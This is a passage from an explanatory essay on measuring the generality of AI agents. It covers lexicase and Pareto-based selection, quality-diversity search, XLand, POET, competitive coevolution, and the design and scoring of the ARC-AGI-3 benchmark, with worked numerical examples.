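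1. Put the whole population in a pool and shuffle the training cases.
2. Take the next case and discard every program whose error on it is higher than the lowest error in the pool.
3. Repeat step 2 until one program is left. If several survive the last case, pick one of them at random.

The cases are in a new random order for every parent. A small population illustrates the effect. It comes from La Cava, Helmuth and colleagues (2017), in *A probabilistic and multi-objective analysis of lexicase selection and epsilon-lexicase selection*, who calculated each program's chance of becoming a parent under lexicase selection and under tournaments of two:

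| Program | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Total error | Lexicase | Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 25% | 28% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 10 | 0% | 28% |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 11 | 33% | 12% |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 12 | 21% | 4% |
| 5 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 21% | 28% |

Suppose the shuffle puts case 2 first. Programs 1 to 4 tie with an error of 2, so only program 5 drops out. If case 3 comes next, program 3 has the lowest error of the four and becomes the parent. Its error on case 4 is twice the lowest in the population, but selection ends before reaching that case.

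Program 2 ties for the lowest total error, yet lexicase selection never selects it. It has the lowest error only on case 2, where three other programs tie with it, and whichever case comes next, one of those three has a lower error. Program 4 has the highest total error but gets 21% of the selections because it does very well on case 1.

La Cava and colleagues prove that lexicase selects a program only if no other program Pareto-dominates it and it has the lowest error in the population on at least one case. One program Pareto-dominates another if its error is no higher on any case and lower on at least one. These two conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because Program 2 meets both and still has no chance of being selected.

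If N and B are the whole population, lexicase selection picks N as the parent whenever one of N's three good tasks comes first, which is 75% of the time, and picks B the other 25%. If the population also includes S, a specialist that scores 100 on task 4 and 0 on the rest, B never reproduces, because it is not the best at any task. Lexicase would therefore be a worse measure of generality than the mean. But it is a search method, so it should be judged by the offspring it leads to. A child that combined N's skill on the first three tasks with S's skill on task 4 would score 100 on all four.

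### Breeding from specialists

Helmuth, Pantridge and Spector (2019), in *Lexicase Selection of Specialists*, examined whether lexicase works well because it selects specialists. Their example uses two programs meant to compute y = x₁² − x₂ on three training cases. The generalist misses the correct outputs by 7, 12 and 8.5, for a total error of 27.5. The specialist misses one by 103, crashes on another, which adds a penalty of 1,000,000, and misses the last by only 0.01, for a total of 1,000,103.01. Comparing totals favours the generalist, although it gets nothing right. If the population held only these two programs, lexicase would choose the specialist whenever the case it missed by 0.01 came first, or one time in three. The specialist may contain a useful piece of the correct program.

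An earlier run had suggested that this happens in practice. Programs had to replace the spaces in a text with line breaks. The first generation to include a solution had 45 different ones, all children of the same parent. By total error, that parent had been in the worst quarter of its generation, and its own parent had been close to the very bottom of the generation before.

Helmuth and colleagues tested whether this was typical on eight exercises from a benchmark based on introductory programming textbooks. They evolved populations of 1,000 programs for up to 300 generations, using either lexicase selection or tournaments of seven. A run succeeded only if it produced a program that passed all the training cases and then a larger set of unseen ones. Lexicase chose parents from the worse half of the population, by total error, in 7.9% of selections, compared with 3.3% for tournaments. (Without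 ties in total error, the tournament figure would be (1/2)⁷, or 0.8%.) Lexicase can choose such parents because it ignores most of the training cases. On seven of the eight problems, it almost never used more than a third of them before only one program was left.

More than nine in ten lexicase parents still came from the better half, so the few from the worse half might have made no difference. Helmuth and colleagues tested this by choosing parents only from the best 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the population by total error. Stricter filters led to significantly fewer successful runs on all eight problems under lexicase selection, but under tournament selection the filter had no significant relationship with success on any of them. Even when only the best 10% could reproduce, the number of successes under tournament selection changed significantly on just one problem.

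This is good evidence that lexicase depends on parents with poor total scores, but the filter also reduces the number of candidates, to 100 at its strictest. *Lexicase Selection Parameter Analysis* (2024) found that lexicase maintains more specialists in larger populations, so having fewer candidates may have caused some of the damage. Removing the same number of programs at random would have separated the two effects. The filter also made the programs' behaviour less varied on seven of the problems. On the eighth, Vector Average, variety increased but success still fell, so lost variety can't explain the whole result.

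A program that solves one of these exercises passes every test case, so it is a generalist by definition. Selecting specialists as parents can therefore produce a general solution. Helmuth and colleagues do not settle how mutation and recombination turn specialists into generalists. *When Specialists Transition to Generalists* (2020) tracked this change in robots that evolved under lexicase to cross walls of different heights. Early individuals established themselves by specialising in a few heights, and successful populations then came under pressure to behave more generally. The robots did not form separate clusters of specialists, so the generalists probably did not come from combining two well-defined types, as in the example with N and S.

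### Refinements and a cheaper rival

Lexicase works poorly when errors are continuous numbers, because two programs rarely tie and the first case then decides almost every selection. Epsilon-lexicase solves this by keeping every program whose error is within a margin of the best. La Cava and colleagues calculate a separate margin for each case. They take the population's median error on the case, measure how far each program's error is from it, and use the median of those distances. The margin shrinks as the programs' errors on a case become more alike.

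Another refinement is down-sampling, which tests each generation on only a small part of the training cases. In results reviewed in *Particularity* (Spector, Ding and Boldi, 2023), ordinary lexicase solved the programming exercise Fizz Buzz in 13 of 100 runs. Using a random 5% of the cases in each generation raised that to 64, and using "informed" samples, which favour cases that different programs solve, raised it to as many as 95. On another exercise, Small or Large, informed samples did worse than random ones, succeeding in 69 runs rather than 93.

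The same review describes a version for neural networks. It trains several copies of an image classifier on different parts of the data, then uses lexicase to choose the copy from which training continues. Compared with ordinary training, this raised accuracy by 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points for six of seven network designs and lowered it for the seventh. Accuracy is an average over images, so a method that selects without averaging can still improve an average.

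Lexicase can be slow because, in the worst case, it checks every program on every case for each parent. *Probabilistic Lexicase Selection* (Ding, Pantridge and Spector, 2023) instead estimates each program's chance of selection once per generation and draws all the parents using those estimates, which was up to ten times faster. The estimates are approximate. In the population of five programs above, the formula gives program 2 a chance of about 4% instead of zero.

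A more basic challenge comes from *Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed?* (Geiger, Briesch and colleagues, 2025), which compared epsilon-lexicase with tournaments of seven on symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a set of data. When each generation used all the training cases, tournaments did significantly worse on two of three artificial problems. With down-sampling, where each generation used only a tenth of the cases, the two methods performed about equally well on those two problems at every noise level. Results on four real data sets were also similar, and tournament selection was considerably faster.

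One possible reason is that an average rewards different things as the sample changes. Most of the artificial problems had 70 training cases, and selection in each generation used only seven of them, so a program that failed badly on a few cases could still be selected when those cases were not in the sample. A single number may therefore be enough for selection if the cases behind it keep changing. However, the result may not extend far beyond regression. Spector and colleagues report that methods based on totals seem to gain less from down-sampling than lexicase does, while Geiger and colleagues found that tournaments gained more.

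Researchers are also testing whether language models can take over the design of selection methods. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Parent Selection in Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression* (2026) tests selection rules that language models write, and *Automating Parent Selection Configuration in Genetic Programming with Agentic AI* (2026) uses AI agents to configure the selection step.

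### Quality-diversity search

Quality-diversity search looks for a collection of individuals that behave differently from one another and are each good of their kind. In its best-known algorithm, MAP-Elites, the researcher first chooses some features of behaviour. For walking robots, these might be the height of the body and the share of time the feet touch the ground. Dividing each feature into ten ranges gives a grid of 100 cells. After placing some random robots in the grid, the algorithm repeats three steps:

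1. Copy a random robot from the grid with small changes.
2. Test the copy and record its performance, such as its speed, along with its features.
3. Find the cell that matches those features. If the cell is empty or holds a slower robot, put the copy there, and otherwise discard it.

A slow robot with an unusual gait can survive because it competes only with robots that walk similarly, and its descendants may be fast.

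Agents within each cell still compete on a single performance number, so the researcher's choice of features affects which agents survive. Suppose performance is the mean score over the four tasks, which is 75 for N and 70 for B. If both agents belong in the same cell, N replaces B. If one feature is the gap between an agent's best and worst results, N has a gap of 100 and B a gap of 0, so they occupy different cells and both survive.

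Researchers often summarise the finished grid by its coverage, which is the share of cells that contain an individual, and its QD-score, which is the total performance of all those individuals. Both measure the collection as a whole and are poor measures of any one member. One hundred robots could fill a grid of 100 cells if each walked across a flat floor at one metre per second with a different gait. The grid would have full coverage and a QD-score of 100, even if none of the robots could change its gait or climb a step. A single robot that could use all 100 gaits would fill only the cell for the gait it used in the test, so its coverage would be 1%.

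A controller that chose the right robot for each situation could turn the collection into something like a general agent. The agent's generality would depend on how well the controller chose, and neither coverage nor the QD-score measures that.

### XLand

DeepMind used Pareto dominance to train a population of agents in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes each task as a combination of a landscape, a goal for each player and the behaviour of the other players. A goal might be to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. An agent earns a point for every time step its goal is met, up to 900 in an episode. There are so many possible landscapes and goals that an agent could practise only a tiny fraction of the tasks.

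Stooke and colleagues wanted agents that fail completely on as few tasks as possible, are competent on as many as possible, and have broad ability rather than narrow skill. They write that these aims "cannot be encapsulated by a single number", because the aims don't give a single ranking of all agents. They rejected the average score because it can hide failures, and the lowest score because one impossible task would keep it at zero for every agent.

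The measure first estimates the best obtainable score on each game, using a mixture of the agents trained so far that picks one at random with the probabilities of a Nash equilibrium. It then divides an agent's score on the game by this estimate. Finally, it sorts the agent's normalised scores from worst to best and takes 51 values, from the 0th percentile (its worst result) to the 50th (its median). One agent counts as better than another only if it is at least as good on all 51 values and better on at least one.

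This rule can't rank N against B, because B is ahead at the bottom, by 70 to 0, and N is ahead at the median, by 100 to 70. The rule does settle some extreme cases. Because it ignores results above the median, an agent that is perfect on 49% of tasks and scores zero on the other 51% loses to any agent with a positive median.

Sorting the scores also makes more agents comparable than a task-by-task comparison would. Suppose one agent scores 90, 90, 90 and 0 on four tasks, and another scores 0, 100, 100 and 100. Neither dominates the other task by task, because the first does better on task 1 and the second does better on the rest. Once sorted, the scores are 0, 90, 90, 90 and 0, 100, 100, 100, so the second agent dominates. But the 51 values don't show which tasks an agent fails, so an agent that can't do task 1 may have the same percentiles as one that can't do task 4.

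### Training on percentiles

Each agent in the population learned by reinforcement learning on its own stream of tasks. Periodically, the training system compared two agents. If one dominated the other, the system replaced the dominated agent's neural network and settings with copies of the other's, then varied the copied settings slightly. If neither dominated, both continued training. At the end of each generation, the researchers selected one agent as a teacher for the next.

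They trained five generations and tested them on 11,746 tasks kept out of training. Participation in the table is the share of tasks on which the agent earned any reward:

| Measure on the test tasks | After two generations | After five generations |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 91% | 95% |
| 10th percentile of normalised scores | 23% | 82% |
| Median normalised score | 79% | 112% |

The first two generations practised achieving a goal and then undoing it. This taught them to explore but didn't teach them to keep a reward, so they earned some reward on most tasks but still had a low 10th percentile. Over the next three generations, scores improved most near the bottom of the distribution, where a mean would have shown the improvement least clearly.

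The median could exceed 100% because the test normalised scores against a fixed set of earlier agents, which the new ones had overtaken. During training, the researchers updated the reference agents after each generation, so the meaning of a given percentage changed. As with AgentBench, adding new agents could also change how two existing ones compared.

Stooke and colleagues found that the final agent earned some reward on every test task a human could solve. This is a weak requirement, since one moment of success out of 900 is enough. A stronger result comes from 42 hand-designed tasks, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. The agent averaged 585 points on these, at least 65% of the best possible score. But these tasks all take place among XLand's coloured blocks and spheres, so they give little information about other kinds of task.

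The choice of training tasks mattered a lot. The full system kept only proposed tasks on which the agent clearly did better than a player acting at random but had not yet fully succeeded. In a set-up similar to the third generation, Stooke and colleagues found that sampling tasks uniformly instead lowered the 10th percentile by about 65% after 20 billion training steps. By contrast, replacing the evolving population with eight agents on fixed settings reduced the best agent's result by about 20%.

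Neither experiment compares selection by dominance with selection by mean score. The 20% benefit comes from the whole population method, including copying networks and adjusting settings, and a population selected by mean score might have gained as much. XLand therefore shows that training with a dominance rule can work on a large scale, but not that the rule produced the agents' breadth.

### When neither agent dominates

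Dominance becomes rarer as the number of measures grows. Suppose two agents are equally good overall, and on each of k independent measures either is equally likely to be ahead. The probability that one of them leads on all k is

$$2 \times \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^k$$

If two agents are compared on independent measures with no ties, the chance that one dominates the other by beating it on every measure is 1/8 for four measures and 1/512 for ten. Genetic programming often uses hundreds of training cases, and La Cava and colleagues note that most programs are then undominated. Dominance is more common when the measures are positively correlated, but the more closely they agree, the less information dominance adds to a single score.

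Dominance also ignores the size of a difference. An agent that scored 99 on all four tasks would not dominate N, because N scores 100 on three of them. The result is the same under XLand's rule, because N's median is one point higher. Almost anyone would prefer the agent that scored 99 on every task, but a training system that discards an agent only when another dominates it would keep both.

Lexicase avoids the deadlock by using a random order of the cases to select an agent. This works well for choosing parents, because over many selections it selects agents with each kind of strength. It works much less well for choosing a finished agent, since the choice between N and B would depend on the order in which the cases happened to be shuffled.

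In practice, the researchers used simpler rules. In its first two generations, XLand compared agents by average participation alone. In the last three, it tested for dominance on only the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles instead of all 51, and the researchers chose the best agent of each generation by its 10th percentile. La Cava and colleagues selected parents without averaging but returned the program with the lowest mean squared error at the end of each run. The programming exercises needed no such rule, because a program that passes every case is correct. A test of general agents rarely has such a solution, so someone who wants to deploy one agent has to decide which failures matter most, for example when choosing between B, which does better on the 10th percentile, and N, which does better on the median.

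## Can evolution produce the tests as well as the agents?

In nature, the importance of a failure depends on how much it reduces reproduction, so nobody has to decide which failures matter most. One bad year can cancel the gains of several good ones, so selection can favour generalists even though nobody set out to reward them.

### When the geometric mean governs

A population's long-run growth follows the geometric mean of its yearly growth factors, because growth compounds. Suppose a population of specialists multiplies by 3 in good years and by 0.2 in bad years, while a population of generalists multiplies by 1.2 every year. If half of the years are good, the specialists have the higher arithmetic mean, 1.6, but their geometric mean is √0.6, or about 0.77. A good year and a bad year together multiply the specialists by 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 and the generalists by 1.44. After five years of each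 kind, 1,000 specialists have shrunk to 78, while 1,000 generalists have grown to about 6,200.

The arithmetic mean still gives the correct expected value. If each year is good or bad at random, the expected size of the specialist population after ten years is 1.6¹⁰ (about 110) times its starting size. More than half of that expectation comes from the one sequence in 1,024 in which all ten years are good. The specialists finish ahead of the generalists only if at least seven of the ten years are good, which happens about 17% of the time.

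Generalists don't always have the higher geometric mean. If bad years multiplied the specialists by 0.6 instead of 0.2, their geometric mean would be 1.34, which is higher than the generalists'. The two populations would tie at a multiplier of 0.48.

In the 1960s the biologist Richard Levins compared variation in time with variation in space. Suppose good and bad conditions exist side by side, and half of each generation grows up in each. The specialists then multiply each year by the arithmetic mean, (3 + 0.2)/2 = 1.6, and overtake the generalists. This assumes that the offspring mix freely and that good places can send out all their surplus. If each place supports only a fixed number of adults, much of the surplus is lost, and different types can persist together, as Howard Levene showed in 1953. With the numbers used here, the population would settle at about 27% specialists. Levins also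 pointed out that an individual may meet many conditions within one lifetime, so good and bad spells can average out before it reproduces.

A lineage can also survive changing conditions without any general individuals. Suppose a second type of specialist multiplies by 3 in bad years and by 0.2 in good ones, and every parent in a lineage has equal numbers of both types of offspring. Half of the offspring do well in any year, so the lineage multiplies by 1.6 every year and outgrows the generalists. Biologists call this bet-hedging. Dan Cohen analysed a natural example in 1966, desert plants whose seeds don't all germinate in the same year.

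The comparison of power means didn't show which exponent a tester should use. For a population that changes over time, the exponent is 0, which gives the geometric mean, because yearly results multiply. An agent like N would leave no descendants after a single year in which only task 4 counted. Benchmark scores don't multiply in this way, so population growth gives no reason to prefer the geometric mean for a leaderboard.

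### The Darwin-Wallace distribution

Natural environments also contain other organisms, which evolve too. In *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011) propose a way to choose the environments for an intelligence test based on this fact. They object that universal intelligence, Legg and Hutter's weighted sum over all computable environments, gives almost no weight to environments that contain other agents. They suggest that using this measure might be like evaluating agents for Mars. They cite a study in which chimpanzees and human children had similar skills with space, quantities and causes, but the children had better social skills.

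Their alternative is a probability distribution over environments that already have agents in them. It comes from the following process:

1. Draw an environment at random, with shorter programs more likely, as in universal intelligence.
2. Draw a fixed number of agents in the same way and place them in the environment. All have the same possible actions and observations, so they differ only in behaviour.
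3. Let every agent act, and give each one a reward between −1 and 1.
4. Let each agent die with a probability that depends on its average reward so far, and replace the dead with newly drawn agents.
5. With a small fixed probability, replace the whole environment with a new one but keep the agents.
6. Return to step 3.

The suggested probability of death is

$$d(R) = \frac{\delta\,(1-R)}{2} + \varepsilon$$

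where R is the agent's average reward, δ sets how much a poor average raises the risk, and ε is the risk that even a perfect agent faces. If δ is 0.1 and ε is 0.01, an agent with the highest possible average dies with probability 1% at each step, and one with the lowest dies with probability 11%.

After i steps, agents that collect high rewards are more common than they were at the start. The Darwin-Wallace distribution of degree i combines a newly drawn environment with agents drawn at these new frequencies. An agent's intelligence would then be its expected result when the environment and the other agents are drawn from this distribution. Sophisticated agents are very rare at low degrees and more common at high ones, just as mammals were far less likely on Earth in the Precambrian than today. Despite its name, the process has no reproduction, inheritance or mutation, because Hernández-Orallo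 and colleagues wanted to isolate the ability to adapt to other agents.

Replacing the environment removes the advantage of an agent that suits only one environment. But step 4 uses an average, so success in some environments can still offset failure in others. If we rescale the results of N and B so that 0 becomes −1 and 100 becomes 1, and the environment keeps switching among their four tasks, N's average reward settles at 0.5 and B's at 0.4. With the values above, N has a 3.5% chance of dying at each step and B has a 4% chance, so N tends to survive longer. The process selects against agents with a single skill, but not necessarily against agents that fail in a minority of environments.

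Like universal intelligence, the distribution depends on Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can compute it. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledge this and add that versions with a computable substitute would still be intractable. The definition also leaves open the number of agents, the number of steps, the death rule and the rate at which environments change.

Their practical substitute is to build tests in stages. Testers put a first group of agents in a shared environment, measure their average rewards, remove mostly the worst and add some new agents. Agents that pass one level then become part of the test for the next. The tests could in principle become harder without limit, since they don't rely on human opponents or human language.

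Hernández-Orallo and colleagues concede that a very able agent might do badly at a low level and drop out, so testers may have to reintroduce it later. The type of reward also affects what the test measures, because rewards that only one agent can take encourage competition, while rewards that a group can share encourage cooperation. The proposal included no experiments, and its designers said its suitability still needed theoretical or empirical support.

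### Enhanced POET

The Darwin-Wallace process draws new environments without regard to what the agents can already do. POET, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, instead develops environments and agents together, so that new tests suit the agents' current level. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) describes an improved version, tested on a simulated two-legged walker that must cross obstacle courses.

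A run starts with a flat course and an untrained agent. Each course has its own agent, which keeps training on that course. Every 150 iterations, the system makes altered copies of courses whose agents are doing well. It discards any copy that is too hard or too easy for the existing agents, then adds the most novel of the rest. Once 40 courses are active, the system archives the oldest whenever it adds a new one. Every 25 iterations, it also tries agents on each other's courses and replaces a course's agent if another does clearly better on it. A way of walking learned on one course can therefore become the starting point for training on another.

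To measure how novel a course is, the system ranks all current and archived agents by their scores on each course. Two courses count as different if the agents rank differently on them. An agent that walks with one leg raised, for example, might come last on flat ground because it wastes energy, but first among tall stumps because it can step over them. Agents rank in the same order on a near-copy of an existing course, so the copy doesn't count as novel. The method needs no information about stumps or slopes, but it took about 82% more computation than a novelty measure designed by hand for this kind of course.

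Wang and colleagues also introduced a measure of progress called ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. A course counts if it was neither too hard nor too easy for all the agents produced up to that point and some agent later solved it. The second condition keeps impossible courses from counting.

The original POET had a similar count at first but levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. The enhanced version kept adding courses throughout its 60,000 iterations, slowing slightly after 30,000. The comparison used five runs of each version and changed two things at once. The original could vary only the roughness of the ground and the size of stumps and gaps, while the enhanced version used small neural networks to draw ground of any shape. Wang and colleagues attribute the original's plateau to its limited set of obstacles, so the result is mainly evidence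 that a generator needs enough variety to keep producing new tests.

A separate experiment supports the idea that the sequence of courses helps agents learn. The researchers chose 15 courses that POET had solved at early, middle and late stages of its runs. Using the same amount of computation, they trained agents with two standard algorithms, either directly on each course or on a series that began flat and gradually became the full course. Both approaches could solve early courses, but neither came close to POET's success on the late ones.

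POET's agents succeed as a collection more than individually. Wang and colleagues tested every agent on the first 80 courses of one run and found none that could solve all or most of them. Agents did poorly on courses much newer than their own, as one would expect, but also had limited success on older ones. ANNECS can therefore rise while every agent remains a specialist, just as a full MAP-Elites grid can contain robots that each have only one gait.

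A generalist agent that could solve every course the generator can produce would stop the ANNECS count from rising, because each new course would be too easy to count. A flat ANNECS curve may therefore mean that the generator can no longer produce novel courses, that the agents have stopped learning, or that one agent can already solve every course the generator produces. Tests of individual agents can distinguish these cases.

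### Testing on courses from other systems

Nasir, Beukman and colleagues (2022), in *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-ended Learning*, ran such tests on a modified version of the system. In Enhanced POET, each agent's neural network has a fixed size. In their version, the networks start small and gain connections as the courses become harder. They compared two variants of their version with two versions of Enhanced POET, one with small networks and one with larger ones.

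The agents from each of the four systems attempted 60 courses, the 20 most recent from each of the other three. The best variant's agents solved 90% of them. Its later agents also did better than its early ones on courses from its own run, including courses they had not trained on. These results suggest that its agents are more general than those in the original Enhanced POET experiment.

The evidence is limited, however, because each system had only two runs. The best variant also used the most computation, which may explain some of its advantage. The 10% describes a system's group of agents, so it doesn't show that any single agent could solve most of the courses. All four systems generated the same kind of walking course. Like the held-out tasks in XLand, the 60 courses test agents on new examples of a familiar kind of task, but not on a different kind.

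### Three meanings of progress

Progress is harder to measure when agents serve as each other's tests. In competitive coevolution, agents evolve against each other, for example as predators and prey or as players of a game. A rising win rate may mean that an agent has improved, that its opponents have become worse, or that it has found a trick that works only on them.

Miconi (2007), in *The Road to Everywhere*, argues that one agent can be better than another only relative to a set of opponents. Suppose agent A beats everyone except Z, and Z loses to everyone except A. Z wins their direct contest, but hardly anyone would call it the better player. Depending on the opponents used for comparison, Miconi distinguishes three kinds of progress:

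| Kind of progress | New agents do better than their ancestors against |
|---|---|
| Local | Their current opponents |
| Historical | All opponents met so far |
| Global | All possible opponents |

Selection directly produces only local progress, which can go in circles when strategies beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors. Researchers can enforce historical progress by keeping an archive of past champions and making new agents play against them. They can't enforce global progress this way, because that would require opponents no agent has met yet.

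Historical progress doesn't guarantee global progress. Miconi describes an experiment by Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano in which predators and prey evolved either against current champions alone or against an archive that also included all past champions. The archive made agents more reliable at beating their own ancestors, but in some circumstances they lost to agents that had evolved without it. The archive had made the challenges less varied, because each new champion was a smaller share of the opposition. After 100 generations, the latest champion would be only 1% of it.

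The usual rule of keeping the agent with the best average can lead to the same problem. Suppose there are ten possible opponents, and agents A and B have met two of them. A beat both and B beat only one, so the algorithm keeps A. If B would beat all of the other eight and A would beat none, the algorithm has discarded an agent that beats nine opponents and kept one that beats two. Miconi cites a proof by Sevan Ficici that this can't happen if the algorithm looks for a Nash equilibrium instead of the best average. A better result against known opponents then implies a better result against all possible opponents. This holds only if the algorithm never discards any information, which soon becomes impractical.

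### Estimating progress against unseen opponents

A sample of unseen opponents can at least give an estimate of global progress. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) takes them from independent runs of the same experiment. The study evolved simulated robots in a square arena three metres wide, where predators tried to touch prey as quickly as possible and prey tried to avoid them. It compared four algorithms, with ten runs of each and the same total of 75 billion simulation steps per run:

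- **Archive** saves the best agent of every generation and draws opponents from all those saved.
- **Maxsolve\*** limits the archive to 25,000 agents and removes those that others outperform consistently.
- **Archive\*** lets ten separate populations contribute to one archive, which makes the opponents more varied.
- **Generalist** has no archive. It trains candidates against 10 of 80 opponents, then tests them against all 80, and a candidate enters the population only if it outperforms one of the worst members.

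The Generalist algorithm uses held-out opponents during evolution, so a change that helps against the ten training opponents but hurts against the other seventy is unlikely to survive.

The researchers then took the best predator and the best prey from each of the 40 runs and matched every predator with every prey. A predator scores close to 1 for a very quick capture and 0 for none, and the prey gets 1 minus the predator's score:

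| Algorithm | Predators' average | Preys' average |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Maxsolve\* | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Archive\* | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Generalist | 0.57 | 0.72 |

The Generalist's lead over each of the others was statistically significant for both predators and prey. All four algorithms made global progress in the long run, but only the Generalist improved consistently from one phase to the next.

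These averages also hide failures against particular opponents. The standard deviations were around 0.4, almost half of the scale. One generally effective predator from the Generalist runs spun harmlessly in place whenever a certain prey moved back and forth in front of it. The average covers 40 opponents with the same bodies in the same arena, so it estimates global progress only under those conditions.

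### Tron players against people

Funes, Sklar and colleagues (1998), in *Animal-Animat Coevolution*, tested evolved programs against opponents from outside the simulation. They put a version of the game Tron online in September 1997 and let visitors play against the programs, which they called robots. In Tron, two players steer motorcycles that leave solid walls behind them, and the first to hit a wall loses. Each robot sensed the distance to the nearest wall in eight directions and could turn left, turn right or go straight.

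Earlier attempts to evolve players only against each other had often ended in what the researchers called "live and let live", where both players moved in tight spirals, as far apart as possible, and neither learned to attack. The online system therefore had two stages. In the background, 1,000 robots evolved by playing a small group of other robots. The ten best then joined a population of 100 that played people, replacing the ten that had done worst against people. Over the first 37,295 games, the robots' win rate against people rose from about 28% to 55%.

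Every robot that reached the website had been among the best against other robots, but Funes, in *Distribution of Players*, found that they ranged from very bad to very good against people, so their skill did not fully carry over. When robots evolved by playing only each other, their performance stopped improving after about 100 generations, and later generations were no better against people. Funes concludes that the robots explored a different set of strategies from the one people use, so success against robots did not measure the same thing as success against people.

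Selection by people made up for much of this. *Evolution as Learning* reports that the population as a whole began below 70% of human players and ended among the best 5%. It also stayed well ahead of the average newcomer from the background process. In *Adapting to the Real Problem*, Funes argues that self-play alone couldn't have raised the system to expert level.

The score used for this selection failed too. For each person a robot had played, it compared how often that person lost to the robot with how often they lost in general, then added up the differences. *New Fitness Measure for the Main Population* reports that some robots scored extremely high without being especially strong, and that selection brought no improvement between about game 170,000 and game 220,000. One likely reason is that the total had no upper limit. Ignoring a correction for people with few games, a robot that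 did 0.1 better than average against 200 people would score 20, while one 0.5 better against 20 people would score only 10. Funes replaced the total with a statistical estimate of each player's strength, based on who had beaten whom, and the population began to improve again.

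## How should a benchmark for general agents be built and reported?

An agent can do well on benchmark tasks, as it can against familiar opponents, because it has practised on them. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by François Chollet, the AI researcher who designed the ARC-AGI tests, argues that skill at a fixed task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can reach almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. For example, Agent57 practised Skiing for 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of continuous play at 60 frames a second, and its final score does not reflect the amount of practice. Chollet concluded that a test should measure how efficiently an agent acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets.

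His first test, ARC-AGI-1, consists of small puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help. But the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how developers could still train a model to do well on them. The model generates puzzles of the same kind, solves them, checks the solutions automatically and trains on the reasoning that worked. Millions of repetitions cover so much of the puzzle space that little in the real test is new.

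The foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, believes this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and its successor, intentionally or not. Its evidence is a line of reasoning from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of plain numbers and didn't mention ARC-AGI, but the model used ARC-AGI's colours for them, green for 3 and magenta for 6. ARC material was almost certainly in the model's training data, though how much of its score depended on this is unknown.

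### How ARC-AGI-3 turns actions into a score

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 turn-based games, which the foundation calls environments. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal, so it has to discover both by acting. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols. Only 25 are public. The other 110 are harder and deliberately use different mechanics, so practice on the public games shouldn't help much.

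Some of the design rules address problems that affect any average. To keep out near-copies, the designers check whether one program could solve two games and be at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. If so, the games are probably too similar. To limit the effect of luck, they require that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, with some leeway for the easy opening levels. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game entered the benchmark only if at least two of them finished it.

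The foundation therefore reports that humans can solve 100% of the environments, but this doesn't mean that a typical person scores 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

The score counts actions. With h for the human baseline on a level, roughly the median count among the people who completed it, and a for the agent's count, the level score is

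$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

If the baseline is 10 actions and the agent takes 100, it earns (10/100)², or 1%. Taking twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%. Without the square it would earn 50%, which the designers considered too generous to an agent that explores blindly. The limit of 1.15 stops a single shortcut from dominating the result, as Beam Rider did for MuZero. (As printed, the formula allows a level score of 132%, while the accompanying text gives the maximum as 115%.)

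The levels of a game come in order, and later ones count for more. In a game with five levels, level 1 has a weight of 1/15, level 2 has 2/15, and so on up to 5/15. Suppose an agent matches the baseline on the first three levels, needs twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is

$$\frac{1 + 2 + 3 + 4 \times 0.25}{15} = \frac{7}{15} \approx 47\%$$

although it completed four levels out of five. A further cap limits the score for a game to the combined weight of the completed levels, here 10/15, so great speed on easy levels can't make up for failing the hard ones.

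To save money, the official test stops an agent once it has used five times the median human number of actions on a level. The run with 100 actions would end at about 50 and earn nothing. An agent stopped on level 2 also loses its chance at levels 3 to 5, which carry 12/15 of the weight. The foundation calls the rule's effect negligible because such a slow level would earn at most 4% anyway, but that figure leaves out the later levels.

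ARC-AGI-3 changes what each game's result measures, but its total is still the plain mean over all games, so it has the usual weakness of a single score. An agent that matches the human baseline in three-quarters of the games and solves nothing in the rest scores 75%. An agent that finishes every game with 20% more actions than the baseline scores 1/1.2², or 69%. These two agents correspond to N and B, and the total ranks them in the same order.

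It also measures only part of what Chollet had in mind. It counts only moves that affect the game, so it leaves out how much the agent thinks and what it learned before the test. Private games keep a developer from training on the test itself, but not from training on thousands of similar games. The foundation tries to exclude systems prepared specially for ARC-AGI-3 from its official results, though it can't inspect how a company trained its model.

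### From 0.5% to 99.9%

The foundation tests commercial models on the 55 semi-private games. At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score on these games, 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%.

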